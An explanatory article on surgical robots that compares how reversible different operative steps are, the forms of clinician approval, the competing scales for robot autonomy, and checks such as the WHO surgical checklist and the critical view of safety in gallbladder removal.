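# Step-by-step approval and levels of autonomy in surgical robots

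## Which surgical steps can be undone, and how a surgeon can approve them

A surgical robot is a powered machine that holds or moves instruments during an operation. Surgeons first used one on a patient in 1985, when an industrial arm, the PUMA 200, held a tube along a planned line into the brain to guide a biopsy needle. Khanom, Ward and colleagues (2026) report in *A Timeline of Clinical Applications of Robots in Cranial Neurosurgery* that the project ended because of concerns about the safety of running a factory machine so close to people. Surgeons have since used the da Vinci system, which reproduces their hand movements and makes no decisions itself, in more than six million procedures.

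Some surgical robots now do part of an operation themselves, such as milling bone for an artificial joint, cutting away prostate tissue, or placing a row of stitches in a pig's bowel. Their designers have had to decide which steps the robot may take alone and which need a clinician's approval first. The choice matters most for irreversible steps, meaning those whose effect on the patient cannot be fully undone without further injury.

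Researchers grade a surgical robot's autonomy on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 5. But a single operation includes both harmless and permanent steps, and one grade for the whole machine doesn't distinguish between them. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review of robots for bowel examination, notes that researchers increasingly describe autonomy task by task, because a robot is rarely autonomous for a whole procedure. Surgeons' approval also applies to individual tasks.

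### Kinds of surgical robot

With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and the instruments inside the patient follow. A separate approval step is hardly needed, because every instrument movement starts with a movement of the surgeon's hand.

A surgeon and a hand-guided robot hold the tool together. With the knee robots Mako and Acrobot, the surgeon pushes the cutter, and the arm resists or blocks any movement out of a region the surgeon planned beforehand, according to Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*. Mako also beeps, vibrates and changes the colours on its screen. The Steady Hand robot from Johns Hopkins University, built for retinal surgery, has no such boundary. It pushes back in proportion to the force at the tip of the tool, which removes the tremor from the surgeon's movement.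 *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) classifies it as shared control.

Other robots execute a stored plan. With ROBODOC, which entered patient care in 1992, the surgeon plans a hip replacement on a three-dimensional model made from CT scans, and a five-axis arm then mills the bone without anyone guiding it by hand. Fan and colleagues call this machine fully autonomous. Khanom and colleagues, using a 2005 classification, classify robots that follow a surgeon's plan while the surgeon watches as supervisory-controlled. Both descriptions fit ROBODOC, because it works alone but carries out choices that a surgeon has already made. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether a robot makes any choices of its own.

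A stored plan suits bone, which keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* that planning before the operation is not viable for tissue that changes shape, such as bowel. Their robot, STAR, draws up its stitching plans during the operation and suggests a new one when the bowel has shifted. Some newer experimental robots use a neural network, trained on recordings of earlier procedures, to determine their movements from live camera images.

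### How far each step can be undone

The two ends of the ranking are easy to fix, while the order in the middle is a matter of judgement.

Moving a camera is the most reversible step. STAR slides its camera back before a stitch and forward again to measure the tissue, many times in one operation. As long as the camera touches nothing, the only downside is the time this takes.

Gripping tissue is the next most reversible step, provided the grip is light and short. In *An in vivo analysis of safe laparoscopic grasping thresholds for colorectal surgery*, Barrie, Russell and colleagues (2018) clamped the colon of a living pig at forces from 10 to 70 newtons for 5, 30 or 60 seconds, then examined the muscle under a microscope. At 50 newtons and above, the gripped muscle differed from ungripped muscle even after 5 seconds. One of the two muscle layers already differed after 30 seconds at a nominal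 20 newtons, though that grip peaked at 46 newtons. They conclude that harder and longer grips raise the risk of irreversible change. The experiment doesn't fully support the word "irreversible", because they killed the pig at the end of the session and could not have seen the tissue recover. They also used only one animal and one type of grasper, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

Surgeons judge this force poorly in keyhole surgery, where they work with long instruments through small openings. Friction in the instrument hides most of what the hand would otherwise feel, and *Design and Validation of a Grasping Force Measuring Vibrotactile Feedback Add-On* notes that surgeons sometimes squeeze much harder than they need to. A robot may not measure the force any better. STAR's force sensor is at the opposite end of the tool from the tip, so it picks up the tool's weight and the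 push of the abdominal wall as well as the contact forces. Saeidi and colleagues count at least seven unknown forces and torques but only six measurements, so they cannot work out the force at the tip.

A surgeon can remove a stitch by cutting the thread and pulling it out, but the punctures remain, and a replacement stitch adds new ones. Saeidi and colleagues therefore treated repositioned needles as a measure of tissue damage, and they also counted the times a surgeon inserted a needle and pulled it straight back out.

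A clip is a small clamp that squeezes a duct or vessel shut. A misplaced clip can often be taken off if someone notices it at once, but it may go unnoticed. A clip on the common bile duct, the main channel from the liver to the gut, is sometimes discovered only months or even years later, when it causes jaundice or stones, as *Endoscopic Management of Benign Pancreaticobiliary Disorders* describes. Clips that dissolve can also cause problems. *Common hepatic duct stenosis secondary to an absorbable ligation clip* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 59-year-old man whose bile duct narrowed after surgeons used one while removing his gallbladder.

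Milling bone cannot be undone. The surgeon can fill a gap with cement, a graft or a larger implant, but none of these restores the original bone.

Dividing a duct or an artery is among the hardest steps to undo, because the cut also interrupts a flow that the body may need. Malipatil, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Laser stricturotomy-assisted rendezvous ERCP and cholangioscopy*, treated a 65-year-old woman whose common bile duct had separated completely during a gallbladder removal, leaving a gap of about 2 centimetres. They could not pass a guidewire across the gap from the gut side, which is common with such injuries, and needed a new laser technique to bridge the ends.

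In every ordinary gallbladder removal, the surgeon makes a permanent cut by clipping and dividing the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. According to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, most major bile duct injuries begin when the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, then competently clips and divides it. So a clinician who approves a cut is mainly confirming that the target is right, and a steady robot arm doesn't help if it is wrong. Surgeons have a formal check for this step. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a similar limit on grading robots by autonomy, since risk ultimately depends on the procedure.

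### Four forms of approval, and what silence does

The forms of approval differ most clearly in what happens when the clinician is distracted, unsure or slow.

| Form | What the clinician does | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Accepts a whole plan before the robot starts | The robot does not start; once the plan has a yes, every step in it goes ahead |
| Step approval | Says yes before one particular step | The robot waits |
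| Asking only when unsure | Answers when the robot signals doubt | The robot waits if it has asked, and carries on if it has not |
| Stop | Halts a robot that would otherwise continue | The robot carries on |

Once the surgeon has approved the plan for a ROBODOC operation, they can only stop the robot, using an emergency button. How much this matters depends on the limits in the plan. The AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) explain in *At the cutting edge* that the surgeon sets the angle, depth and outline of the cut beforehand, and the machine cannot work outside them. These limits protect the patient from a robot that strays from its plan, but not from a plan that was wrong or no longer fits because the tissue has moved.

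Step approval looks like the safest of the four because the robot doesn't proceed until the clinician approves, but it has two risks. A robot that waits with its jaws closed on bowel keeps squeezing it, and the pig experiment suggests that the time under pressure is itself harmful. A clinician who has approved twenty good stitches may also well check the next one less carefully, and STAR needed between 17 and 24 to join a pig's bowel.

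If the robot requests approval only when its uncertainty is high, the clinician avoids most of those questions but has to rely on the robot to detect problems. STAR uses a simple, related method. After each stitch, it compares a new image with the old one and suggests a new plan if any marker on the tissue has moved more than 3 millimetres, because a shift of that size takes up more than half the tool's jaw. It also warns the operator when it predicts that the tool will hit tissue. Both prompts depend on fixed thresholds for camera measurements, so a problem that doesn't change those measurements won't trigger a prompt.

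A designer can combine the forms. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for robots that steer wires through blood vessels. The system submits a plan for each subtask to the clinician and carries it out under close supervision. If the expert is in another hospital, the system should also pause automatically when it detects a fault. The proposal is for future machines and does not address what happens when the system fails to detect a fault.

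### One bowel stitch, step by step

An anastomosis joins two ends of a tube in the body so that the join does not leak. STAR makes one in the bowel with a motorised suturing tool, and each stitch has four parts.

The bowel rises and falls with the patient's breathing, so the robot times the tool's approach to reach the tissue at the end of a breath, when the bowel is still. Stopping during the approach delays the operation by a few seconds.

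The jaw then encloses the tissue. It has to take in both layers, one from each end of the bowel, because a stitch through only one would not join the ends. The robot holds this position until the end of the next breath, which takes a little over four seconds at 14 breaths a minute, the rate used in the tests on artificial bowel. This is the operator's last chance to open the jaw and back away with no effect on the bowel beyond a short squeeze.

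The needle then takes half a second to pass through the tissue, well within the 1.1 seconds or so for which the tissue stays still. That speed is good engineering, but it leaves a person who sees the needle start in the wrong place almost no time to react. A stop is therefore close to useless for this movement, and only approval beforehand gives the operator real control. When Saeidi and colleagues moved on to live pigs, they required the operator to approve the firing of the needle. STAR had no sensor to confirm that both layers were in the jaw, so the person watching the screen had to check. The team planned to add such a sensor.

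Last, an assistant clears the loose thread and the robot pulls it tight. After that, correcting a misplaced stitch requires another attempt with the tool shifted slightly, which makes another set of holes. In a running suture, where one thread forms many stitches, removing one also tends to loosen the stitches next to it.

### Why results weaken on the way to living tissue

Engineers usually test a surgical robot first on a phantom, a model made of artificial tissue. Ex vivo tests use real tissue removed from a body; it has the right texture but does not breathe or bleed. In vivo tests take place in a living animal or person.

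STAR needed about twice as many corrections per stitch in live pigs as on artificial bowel. On artificial bowel it placed 118 stitches with 20 corrections, or 0.17 per stitch. In four live pigs it placed 86 stitches with 29 corrections, or 0.34 per stitch, even though the operators had more chances to intervene. Some of the causes that Saeidi and colleagues list are hard to reproduce in a phantom: swollen tissue no longer fitted the jaw, gas leaked from the abdomen, and the tool bent where it passed through the abdominal wall. The pigs also differed in size, which affected the robot's reach. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, adds that the bowel moves on its own and that different organs can look alike.

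Between phantoms and live pigs, STAR's performance dropped much more in handling tissue than in watching it. The part of STAR that recognises pauses in breathing was right in 91.5% of the phantom tests and 90% of the samples from live pigs, presumably because the team had trained it on recordings of pig operations from the start.

Mistakes may do more harm in other parts of the body than in the bowel. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that breathing movement and the nearby great vessels will delay the use of autonomous robots in the chest. There is also less evidence from more realistic tests. Partly for ethical reasons, Saeidi and colleagues used STAR on only four pigs and compared them with a single pig that a surgeon stitched by hand.

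## Scales that grade how much a surgical robot decides

Most scales of surgical autonomy build on *Medical robotics*, a two-page editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) noted that engineers had defined levels of automation for cars but not for medical robots, and they proposed six levels. The twelve authors were mostly roboticists, joined by the head of a neurosurgery division and a science fiction writer. Their levels cover every kind of medical robot, and one example is an artificial leg.

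- Level 0, no autonomy: the robot follows the user's commands. Teleoperated robots belong here, even those that scale the surgeon's movements down, because the instrument still makes the movement the surgeon wanted.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the robot guides or supports a movement while the human keeps continuous control. One example is a virtual fixture, a software boundary like Mako's.
- Level 2, task autonomy: a human starts a specific task and the robot performs it. The surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, then watches the robot sew and intervenes if necessary.
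- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the system works out strategies for a task, and a human either selects one or approves the one that the system has selected.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, much as a trainee surgeon operates while a senior surgeon watches.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot performs an entire operation and needs no human. In 2017 the authors considered this science fiction.

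### What changes at Level 2 and at Level 3

The surgeon's control is continuous at Level 1 and discrete at Level 2. A hand-guided cutter such as Mako advances only while the surgeon pushes it. A Level 2 robot starts on the surgeon's command and works until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, draw this handover as a switch that passes control to the machine for the length of the task.

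A surgeon who looks away and stops pushing therefore stops the cut at Level 1, but at Level 2 the cut continues. For irreversible steps, the boundary between these levels may be the most important on the scale, and it comes well before the level at which a robot makes its own plans.

At Level 3, the robot takes over devising the strategy, which the surgeon does at Level 2. Attanasio and colleagues describe this change in terms of parameters, the details a robot needs before it can start. The surgeon supplies all of them at Level 2, whereas a Level 3 suturing robot would find the stitch points and the length of each suture from live images, then sew once the surgeon had approved the plan.

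Level 3 requires human approval by definition. A robot that devised its own strategy and began without approval would fall outside Level 3, however well it worked. A manufacturer that removed the approval step to save time would change the robot's level as well as its user interface.

The definition does not specify how much approval is required. A single approval at the start of the operation would satisfy it, as would approval before every stitch. Yang and colleagues add that a Level 3 surgical robot can perform a task without close oversight, which suggests that they had plan approval in mind. Their only concrete example is a powered leg that senses when its wearer wants to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention, and it is unclear what the wearer approves in that case.

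Attanasio and colleagues expect a Level 3 robot to update its plan in real time during the task, so the robot may carry out a somewhat different plan from the one the surgeon approved. Their definition doesn't specify how large a change needs a new approval. STAR's designers had to choose their 3-millimetre threshold themselves.

### Splitting autonomy into four functions

In May 2017, two months after the editorial, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical devices, issued the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment*. The report advises manufacturers on managing the risks of any electrical medical device with some autonomy. Its worked examples include a robot that reshapes bone, a teleoperated surgical robot and an automated defibrillator. It also covers the operator's reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction.

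The report's central idea is to divide autonomy into four functions, any of which a human or a computer can perform. Nagy and Haidegger (2020), in *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels*, define them roughly as follows, with a bowel stitch as an illustration here:

- Generating means working out the possible options, such as the places where the next stitch could go.
- Selecting means deciding on one of them.
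- Executing means carrying it out, in this case driving the needle through the tissue.
- Monitoring means gathering information about the patient, the equipment, the operator and the surroundings.

An assessor can score each function from 0 for fully manual to 1 for fully autonomous, add the scores and rescale the total to run from 0 to 1. The result is compact, but it can hide differences in risk. If the four functions count equally, a robot that only executes and a planning program that only generates options both score 0.25, yet a surgeon can reject a bad suggestion before it harms the patient, while a bad cut is permanent. IEC also lists a weighted method and a descriptive method, which assigns a device to the closest of several written descriptions.

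Nagy and Haidegger reproduce a descriptive scale with ten grades, numbered 0 to 9, derived from earlier work on industrial automation. At grade 5, the equipment selects an option but waits for the operator's consent before carrying it out. At grade 8, it selects an option and carries it out without waiting for consent, while the operator watches and intervenes if necessary. This distinction is useful for approval, but the six-level scales blur it.

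Lee and colleagues combined the four functions with six levels like Yang's and used surgeons' feedback to clarify the division of work. The following table is based on their definitions. A surgeon may also supervise at any level.

| Level | Who generates options | Who selects one | Who executes it | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
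| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 3 | Robot, and the surgeon may revise them | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, subject to the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot |
| 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

At Level 2 the robot carries out a task. At Level 3 it also generates several proposals, and the surgeon chooses among them or changes them. At Level 4 it selects a single plan, which the surgeon accepts or rejects. At Level 5 the robot no longer needs the surgeon's approval.

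The 2017 scale by Yang and colleagues counts a robot as Level 3 if a human approves a strategy that the robot selected. Lee and colleagues describe the same arrangement under Level 4. A robot that shows the surgeon one plan for approval or rejection can therefore be at either level, depending on the scale.

Some designers now describe their machines function by function. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, propose an assistant at Levels 2 to 3 for operations through small openings or natural passages. They divide the selecting function between the surgeon and the system. The surgeon chooses the task, and the system may choose only among small movements within safety limits approved beforehand. The surgeon can override it at any moment. They have not built the complete system, but their description shows what the surgeon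 would approve much more clearly than "Level 2 to 3" does.

### Haidegger's revision and Attanasio's review

Two years after the editorial, Tamás Haidegger, a robotics researcher in Budapest, published a revised scale in *Autonomy for Surgical Robots* (Haidegger, 2019). He presented it as a practical way to assess current and future machines, and argued that the lack of benchmarks and standards was holding back the development of autonomous ones. He kept six levels but changed what several of them mean.

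He complained mainly about the middle of Yang's scale, where most existing autonomous functions fall. Nagy and Haidegger object that the scale does not measure how much human supervision a robot needs at those levels. A supervisor has to know what is happening well enough to take over in time, which engineers call situation awareness.

Haidegger therefore renamed Level 3 "supervised autonomy". A robot at this level can complete large sections of an operation and make minor decisions, but a human supervises all its actions and is assumed to have situation awareness. This is hard to reconcile with Yang's 2017 definition, under which a Level 3 robot can do a task without close oversight.

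At Haidegger's Level 4, the robot carries out a complete procedure following a plan that a human has approved, and the human can only press an emergency stop. The robot must also be able to finish if it asks for help and the human fails to respond properly. Lee and colleagues set a similar condition for their Level 4. The robot may request help when its uncertainty passes a safe limit, but it must be able to complete the procedure without any intervention.

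Under this condition, a robot that stops before each doubtful cut and waits indefinitely for a surgeon's answer cannot reach Level 4 on either scale. Waiting may still be safer when the next step is irreversible, so a higher level does not mean a better design. A manufacturer may have to give up step-by-step approval to reach a higher level.

Attanasio and colleagues kept the 2017 levels and matched them to surgical tasks and the technology each would need. They also distinguished "automatic" from "autonomous" behaviour. An automatic machine is predictable, makes only small adjustments, and fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous one can respond to a large change by making a new plan. On this view, a robot that mills bone along a fixed path is automatic, however little the surgeon does while it works. Nagy and Haidegger report that IEC/TR 60601-4-1 recommends against using words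 like "automatic".

The difference between Levels 2 and 3 remains small in their review, even with careful definitions. They place an earlier version of STAR at Level 2, because the surgeon draws the outline of the suture and the robot calculates where each stitch goes. They discuss another experimental system under Level 3, in which the surgeon marks the region of interest and the robot plans the needle's path, including the entry points. A human indicates where to sew in both systems, and they differ only in how much of the plan that mark determines.

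### One machine at several levels

Cars have a widely used standard for levels of automation, J3016 from the engineering body SAE. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) notes that surgical robots had no universal equivalent. Authors apply whichever scale they prefer, or adapt one.

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) argue in *Surgery 4.0* that surgeons accepted highly autonomous devices long ago without calling them that. In this perspective article, which comes from a French-led initiative on the future of the operating room, they grade familiar machines on a six-level scale. The table compares their grades with those of the other scales. A dash means the source gives no clear grade for that machine or task.

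| Machine or task | Yang and colleagues | Nagy and Haidegger | Attanasio and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Gumbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand-guided tool with a software boundary | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Stitching where the surgeon has marked | 2 | – | 2 | – | – |
| Removing prostate tissue with AquaBeam | – | – | 2 | 2 | – |
| Drilling or milling bone to a plan | – | 2 | – | 3 | 4 |

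The scales disagree about teleoperation mostly because they start numbering at different points. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for operations without robotic equipment, so every surgical robot is at Level 1 or above. Nagy and Haidegger do the same, and note that traditional robotics standards treat teleoperation as having no autonomy. This difference can mislead a reader who compares two papers, because "Level 1" may mean a robot that resists a wrong movement or one that only copies the surgeon's movements.

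There is a deeper disagreement over bone-milling robots. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at Level 3. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) identifies this robot as ROBODOC under a new name. Lee's team based the rating on who devises the plan. The robot's planning software designs a procedure for the individual patient, and the surgeon reviews it before the robot cuts.

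Gumbs and colleagues describe much the same sequence. The surgeon validates a plan and lines it up with the patient's anatomy, then the robot removes the bone under supervision. They call this Level 4 because a machine rather than a surgeon's hand changes the tissue, though they accept that the autonomy is programmed, not learned. They apply the same reasoning to the lasers that reshape the cornea.

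There is also a case for placing ROBODOC at Level 2, because the surgeon makes the plan on a computer and the robot only carries it out, which fits Yang and colleagues' definition of task autonomy. Nagy and Haidegger give image-guided bone drilling as an example of Level 2, but they have short tasks in mind. Their description of Level 4, with an approved plan and only an emergency stop, also resembles ROBODOC, although milling is only one part of a joint replacement, which counts against Level 4.

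Lee's Level 3 is the most defensible of these grades for a robot whose software proposes the plan, and Level 2 is the most defensible for one whose surgeon draws it up. Level 4 is the least helpful, because on the 2017 scale it means a robot that makes medical decisions, and a mill following an approved path makes none. All three grades are less informative than the facts they share, which are that a surgeon approves a plan, a robot cuts bone, and the surgeon can stop it.

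Judgements about the whole field vary even more. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some devices and procedures had already reached Level 3. In 2021, Attanasio and colleagues placed commercial surgical robots firmly at Level 0, although in the same review they call AquaBeam a remarkable example of a Level 2 system in the operating room. Gumbs and colleagues consider the pacemaker to be effectively at Level 5, since it senses, decides and acts for years without a clinician. Haidegger's Level 5 is far more demanding, because the robot has to succeed where even the best human operator would fail.

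A coarser scale would avoid some of these arguments. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* uses four levels: direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. It defines supervised autonomy as a robot executing surgical tasks with some autonomy while a surgeon supervises. That definition covers bone milling regardless of who wrote the plan, but it doesn't distinguish a robot that asks for approval before every stitch from one that never asks.

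### Share of the work and size of the harm

Even if everyone agreed on one scale and applied it the same way, a level would still measure how much of the work the machine does, not how much harm a single step can cause.

The grades that Lee and colleagues gave to existing robots support this objection. Their Level 2 includes Senhance, which can move the camera automatically, and AquaBeam, which permanently removes prostate tissue. Their Level 3 includes one robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants and another that mills the hip and knee. A surgeon using a teleoperated robot, at the bottom of the scale, can still cut through the wrong duct.

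Engineers working on a safety standard for surgical robots instead set its scope by invasiveness. Chinzei, who led the project but was writing in his own name, explains that the draft covered robots whose instruments invade the body, whatever their control method. He says it focused on invasiveness because an event that does no harm outside the patient can be fatal inside.

Levels still matter to safety despite this objection. The expected harm from a step depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely someone is to prevent it. A robot's level has little effect on how bad the mistake would be, but it matters more to whether a person could catch it. Nagy and Haidegger similarly argue that autonomy does not necessarily rise and fall with risk, but strongly affects how a manufacturer has to manage risk. After a malfunction, a surgeon who has been watching passively may have lost track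 of the situation and be unable to take over, so a highly autonomous robot has to rely more on its own safeguards.

Yang and colleagues can also reply that they offered their 2017 levels as "one possible framework" to stimulate discussion, chiefly about regulation, and never as a safety grade. They worried that a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be practising medicine as well as being a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices but leaves the practice of medicine to medical societies. Yang and colleagues suggested that the FDA might certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed it as it licenses human surgeons. The machine's share of the decisions is a sensible thing to measure for that debate.

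They also acknowledged that a Level 3 robot that helps someone at home and a Level 3 surgical robot can pose very different technical and regulatory problems. Unlike cars, medical robots face a practically limitless range of tasks, environments and risks, so they called for general categories to describe these too. This is a large concession, because it means that a level was never complete without its context of use.

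The reply is a good defence of the editorial but a weaker defence of how people have used its levels since. Even Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunctions to increase as human oversight decreased. That is plausible for two robots doing the same task, but it does not hold across different tasks, because an unwatched camera holder is less dangerous than a closely watched bone mill. Gumbs and colleagues go further and argue that an operating room is safe only when someone has named, evaluated and governed the autonomy level of every tool in it. Evaluation and governance would help, but a level number alone would add little, because the same bone mill can be at Level 2, 3 or 4.

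In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger (2022) supplement the level of autonomy with two scales, each running from 1 to 5. One grades the surroundings, from a simple training model to living tissue that moves and changes shape. The other grades how much understanding the task requires, from moving pegs on a training board to stopping acute bleeding.

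These additions show how demanding a robot's test was, which helps when comparing a result on silicone with one in a live animal. They don't measure reversibility. Nagy and Haidegger give debridement, the removal of damaged tissue, as an example of a simple surgical task at grade 3, and suturing as an example of an advanced one at grade 4. Debridement is less reversible despite its lower grade, because a surgeon can take out a stitch but cannot put back tissue that a robot has cut away.

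Another proposal is to grade each phase of a procedure rather than the whole robot. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023), a review of robots that travel through blood vessels and other passages, finds that Haidegger's scale doesn't clearly mark where human control ends and automation begins in a particular phase or step. It recommends grading from the bottom up because the phases of one procedure can be at different levels. Lee and colleagues instead grade each robot by its most autonomous function, so a single automated feature can set the level for a machine that the surgeon otherwise steers by hand. Grading each phase would at least link the grade more closely to a particular cut or stitch, and the designer could also record whether that action can be undone and who has to approve it first.

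## Checks surgeons make before they cut

Surgeons performed irreversible steps long before robots did, and they have built checks around some of these steps. Researchers have compared patient outcomes before and after hospitals adopted one of these checks. Such evidence is rare for robots, which engineers mostly test on models and animals.

The pause before the first incision resembles plan approval for a surgical robot, because the team confirms the patient and the procedure once and then goes ahead. The critical view of safety, a rule for gallbladder removal, is more like step approval, because it applies to one particular cut.

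### The pause before the first incision

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, just before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the second point, everyone stops for a "time-out" to confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and where on the body it will take place. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss. The team also checks that the patient received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

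For *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, both rich and poor. They compared patients treated in the same operating rooms before and after the change, and found that deaths fell by almost half.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, where hospitals adopted checklists between June 2008 and September 2010. From July 2010, the province required them to report publicly how often they used the checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used health records from 101 of these hospitals to compare a three-month period ending three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with one beginning three months after. They found no significant fall in deaths or in complications overall.

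| | Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the "before" group | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| Size of the "after" group | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Unplanned return to the operating room | 2.4% to 1.8% | 1.94% to 1.78% |

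In Ontario, the odds of death after hospitals adopted the checklist were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That range runs from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so the result does not prove that the checklist had no effect. But it doesn't fit the near-halving at the eight hospitals.

The eight-hospital result is also weak evidence that confirmation itself helps, because the checklist changed several things at once. One hospital already confirmed every patient's identity and the site of the operation before the study began, yet its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, and a drop in wound infections from 20.5% to 3.6% was enough to account for the whole improvement. That hospital began confirming identity and site, but the share of its patients who received antibiotics properly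 also rose from 30% to 96%, which is a much more likely explanation for fewer infections.

Neither team's list of complications included operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, the mistakes the confirmation is meant to catch. Both teams tested a whole package, so their results give little evidence of how well its central question works. Haynes and colleagues thought the improvement probably had several causes. They could not rule out that staff did better because they knew someone was measuring them, although complications fell just as clearly when no observer was in the room.

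### Performed or only ticked

Supporters of the checklist replied that many Ontario teams had probably not carried it out properly. Hospitals reported their own compliance, usually through a coordinator who noted whether the team had completed the list. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance for early 2013, well after the period that Urbach and colleagues studied. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote the editorial accompanying their paper. The Hospitalist reported on it under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

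Bryce Taylor and three co-authors criticized Urbach's study at length in *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, published by Longwoods. Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. The co-authors pointed out that nobody audited the compliance figures, and argued that Urbach's team had measured too early and included so many low-risk operations that the average would hide any benefit to sicker patients.

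The point about auditing is good, but the one about low-risk operations is weaker, because Urbach and colleagues also analysed riskier groups separately. Deaths after emergency procedures fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, a relative fall about as small as the one across all patients, and again not statistically significant. Taylor and his co-authors also had a stake in the answer, since two of them had led the Toronto part of the WHO study and the other two worked for the Scottish government, whose checklist programme they praised. They called the WHO study controlled, but it had no control group and used the same before-and-after design as the Ontario study. They also took a P value of 0.07 to mean 93% confidence that 70 people had died for lack of the checklist. That P value means only that a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the checklist had no effect.

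Other evidence supports their suspicion that staff can complete the form without completing the checks. Even at the eight hospitals, staff carried out all six of the safety measures that Haynes and colleagues tracked for only 56.7% of patients after the checklist was introduced, up from 34.2%. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that teams at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal paused before the incision in 67% of emergency operations and identified the patient in only 53%.

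*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13 studies, but none is a randomised trial, which might have settled the argument. The argument is also flawed, because if a checklist counts as used only when a team uses it sincerely, its supporters can blame any failure on insincerity. The Ontario figures are arguably more relevant to someone designing an approval step, because they describe what happens when an authority requires a check and busy people carry it out. A robot can be built to stay still until someone presses a button, but this doesn't ensure that the person has looked first.

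### The critical view of safety

The time-out comes too early to protect the bile duct, because nobody can see the duct before the operation starts. Surgeons removing a gallbladder therefore have a separate check just before they clip and divide the cystic duct. Steven Strasberg and colleagues introduced it in 1995 as the critical view of safety. AORN's *Your Road to Safer Lap Choles*, a guide from an association of operating-room nurses, lists three conditions:

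- The surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the lower edge of the liver.
- The surgeon has separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, exposing the surface it was attached to.
- Two structures, and only two, can be seen entering the gallbladder. They should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery.

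The check is meant to stop surgeons from mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct. The common duct continues up towards the liver instead of ending at the gallbladder, and a surgeon is more likely to notice this once the triangle is clear. If one of the conditions is not met, the surgeon has to keep dissecting, which reveals more about the anatomy than a second look would.

No large trial has shown that the critical view prevents injuries, and such a trial would be hard to run. If injuries occur in one in 1,000 operations, a common estimate, then by a standard calculation a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a halving of that rate. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* gives a higher rate of 0.3 to 0.7%, about three times that of open surgery, and notes that it has persisted despite better training and the use of the critical view. *CasCVS-Net*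 (2026), a paper on software for assessing the view, cites evidence that operations in which surgeons reach it are safer. Part of that link may reflect differences between patients, because a gallbladder without much inflammation is easier to expose and safer to remove.

Surgeons also clip without the view more often than the rule would suggest. The American surgical society SAGES collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions, each showing the last 90 seconds before the first clip, and had three experts rate each one. The experts judged the view inadequate in 733 of the videos, based on counts in *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026). Some of those surgeons may have had a good view before the recorded 90 seconds, but the number still suggests that surgeons do not routinely complete the check before clipping.

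### How a careful surgeon cuts the wrong duct

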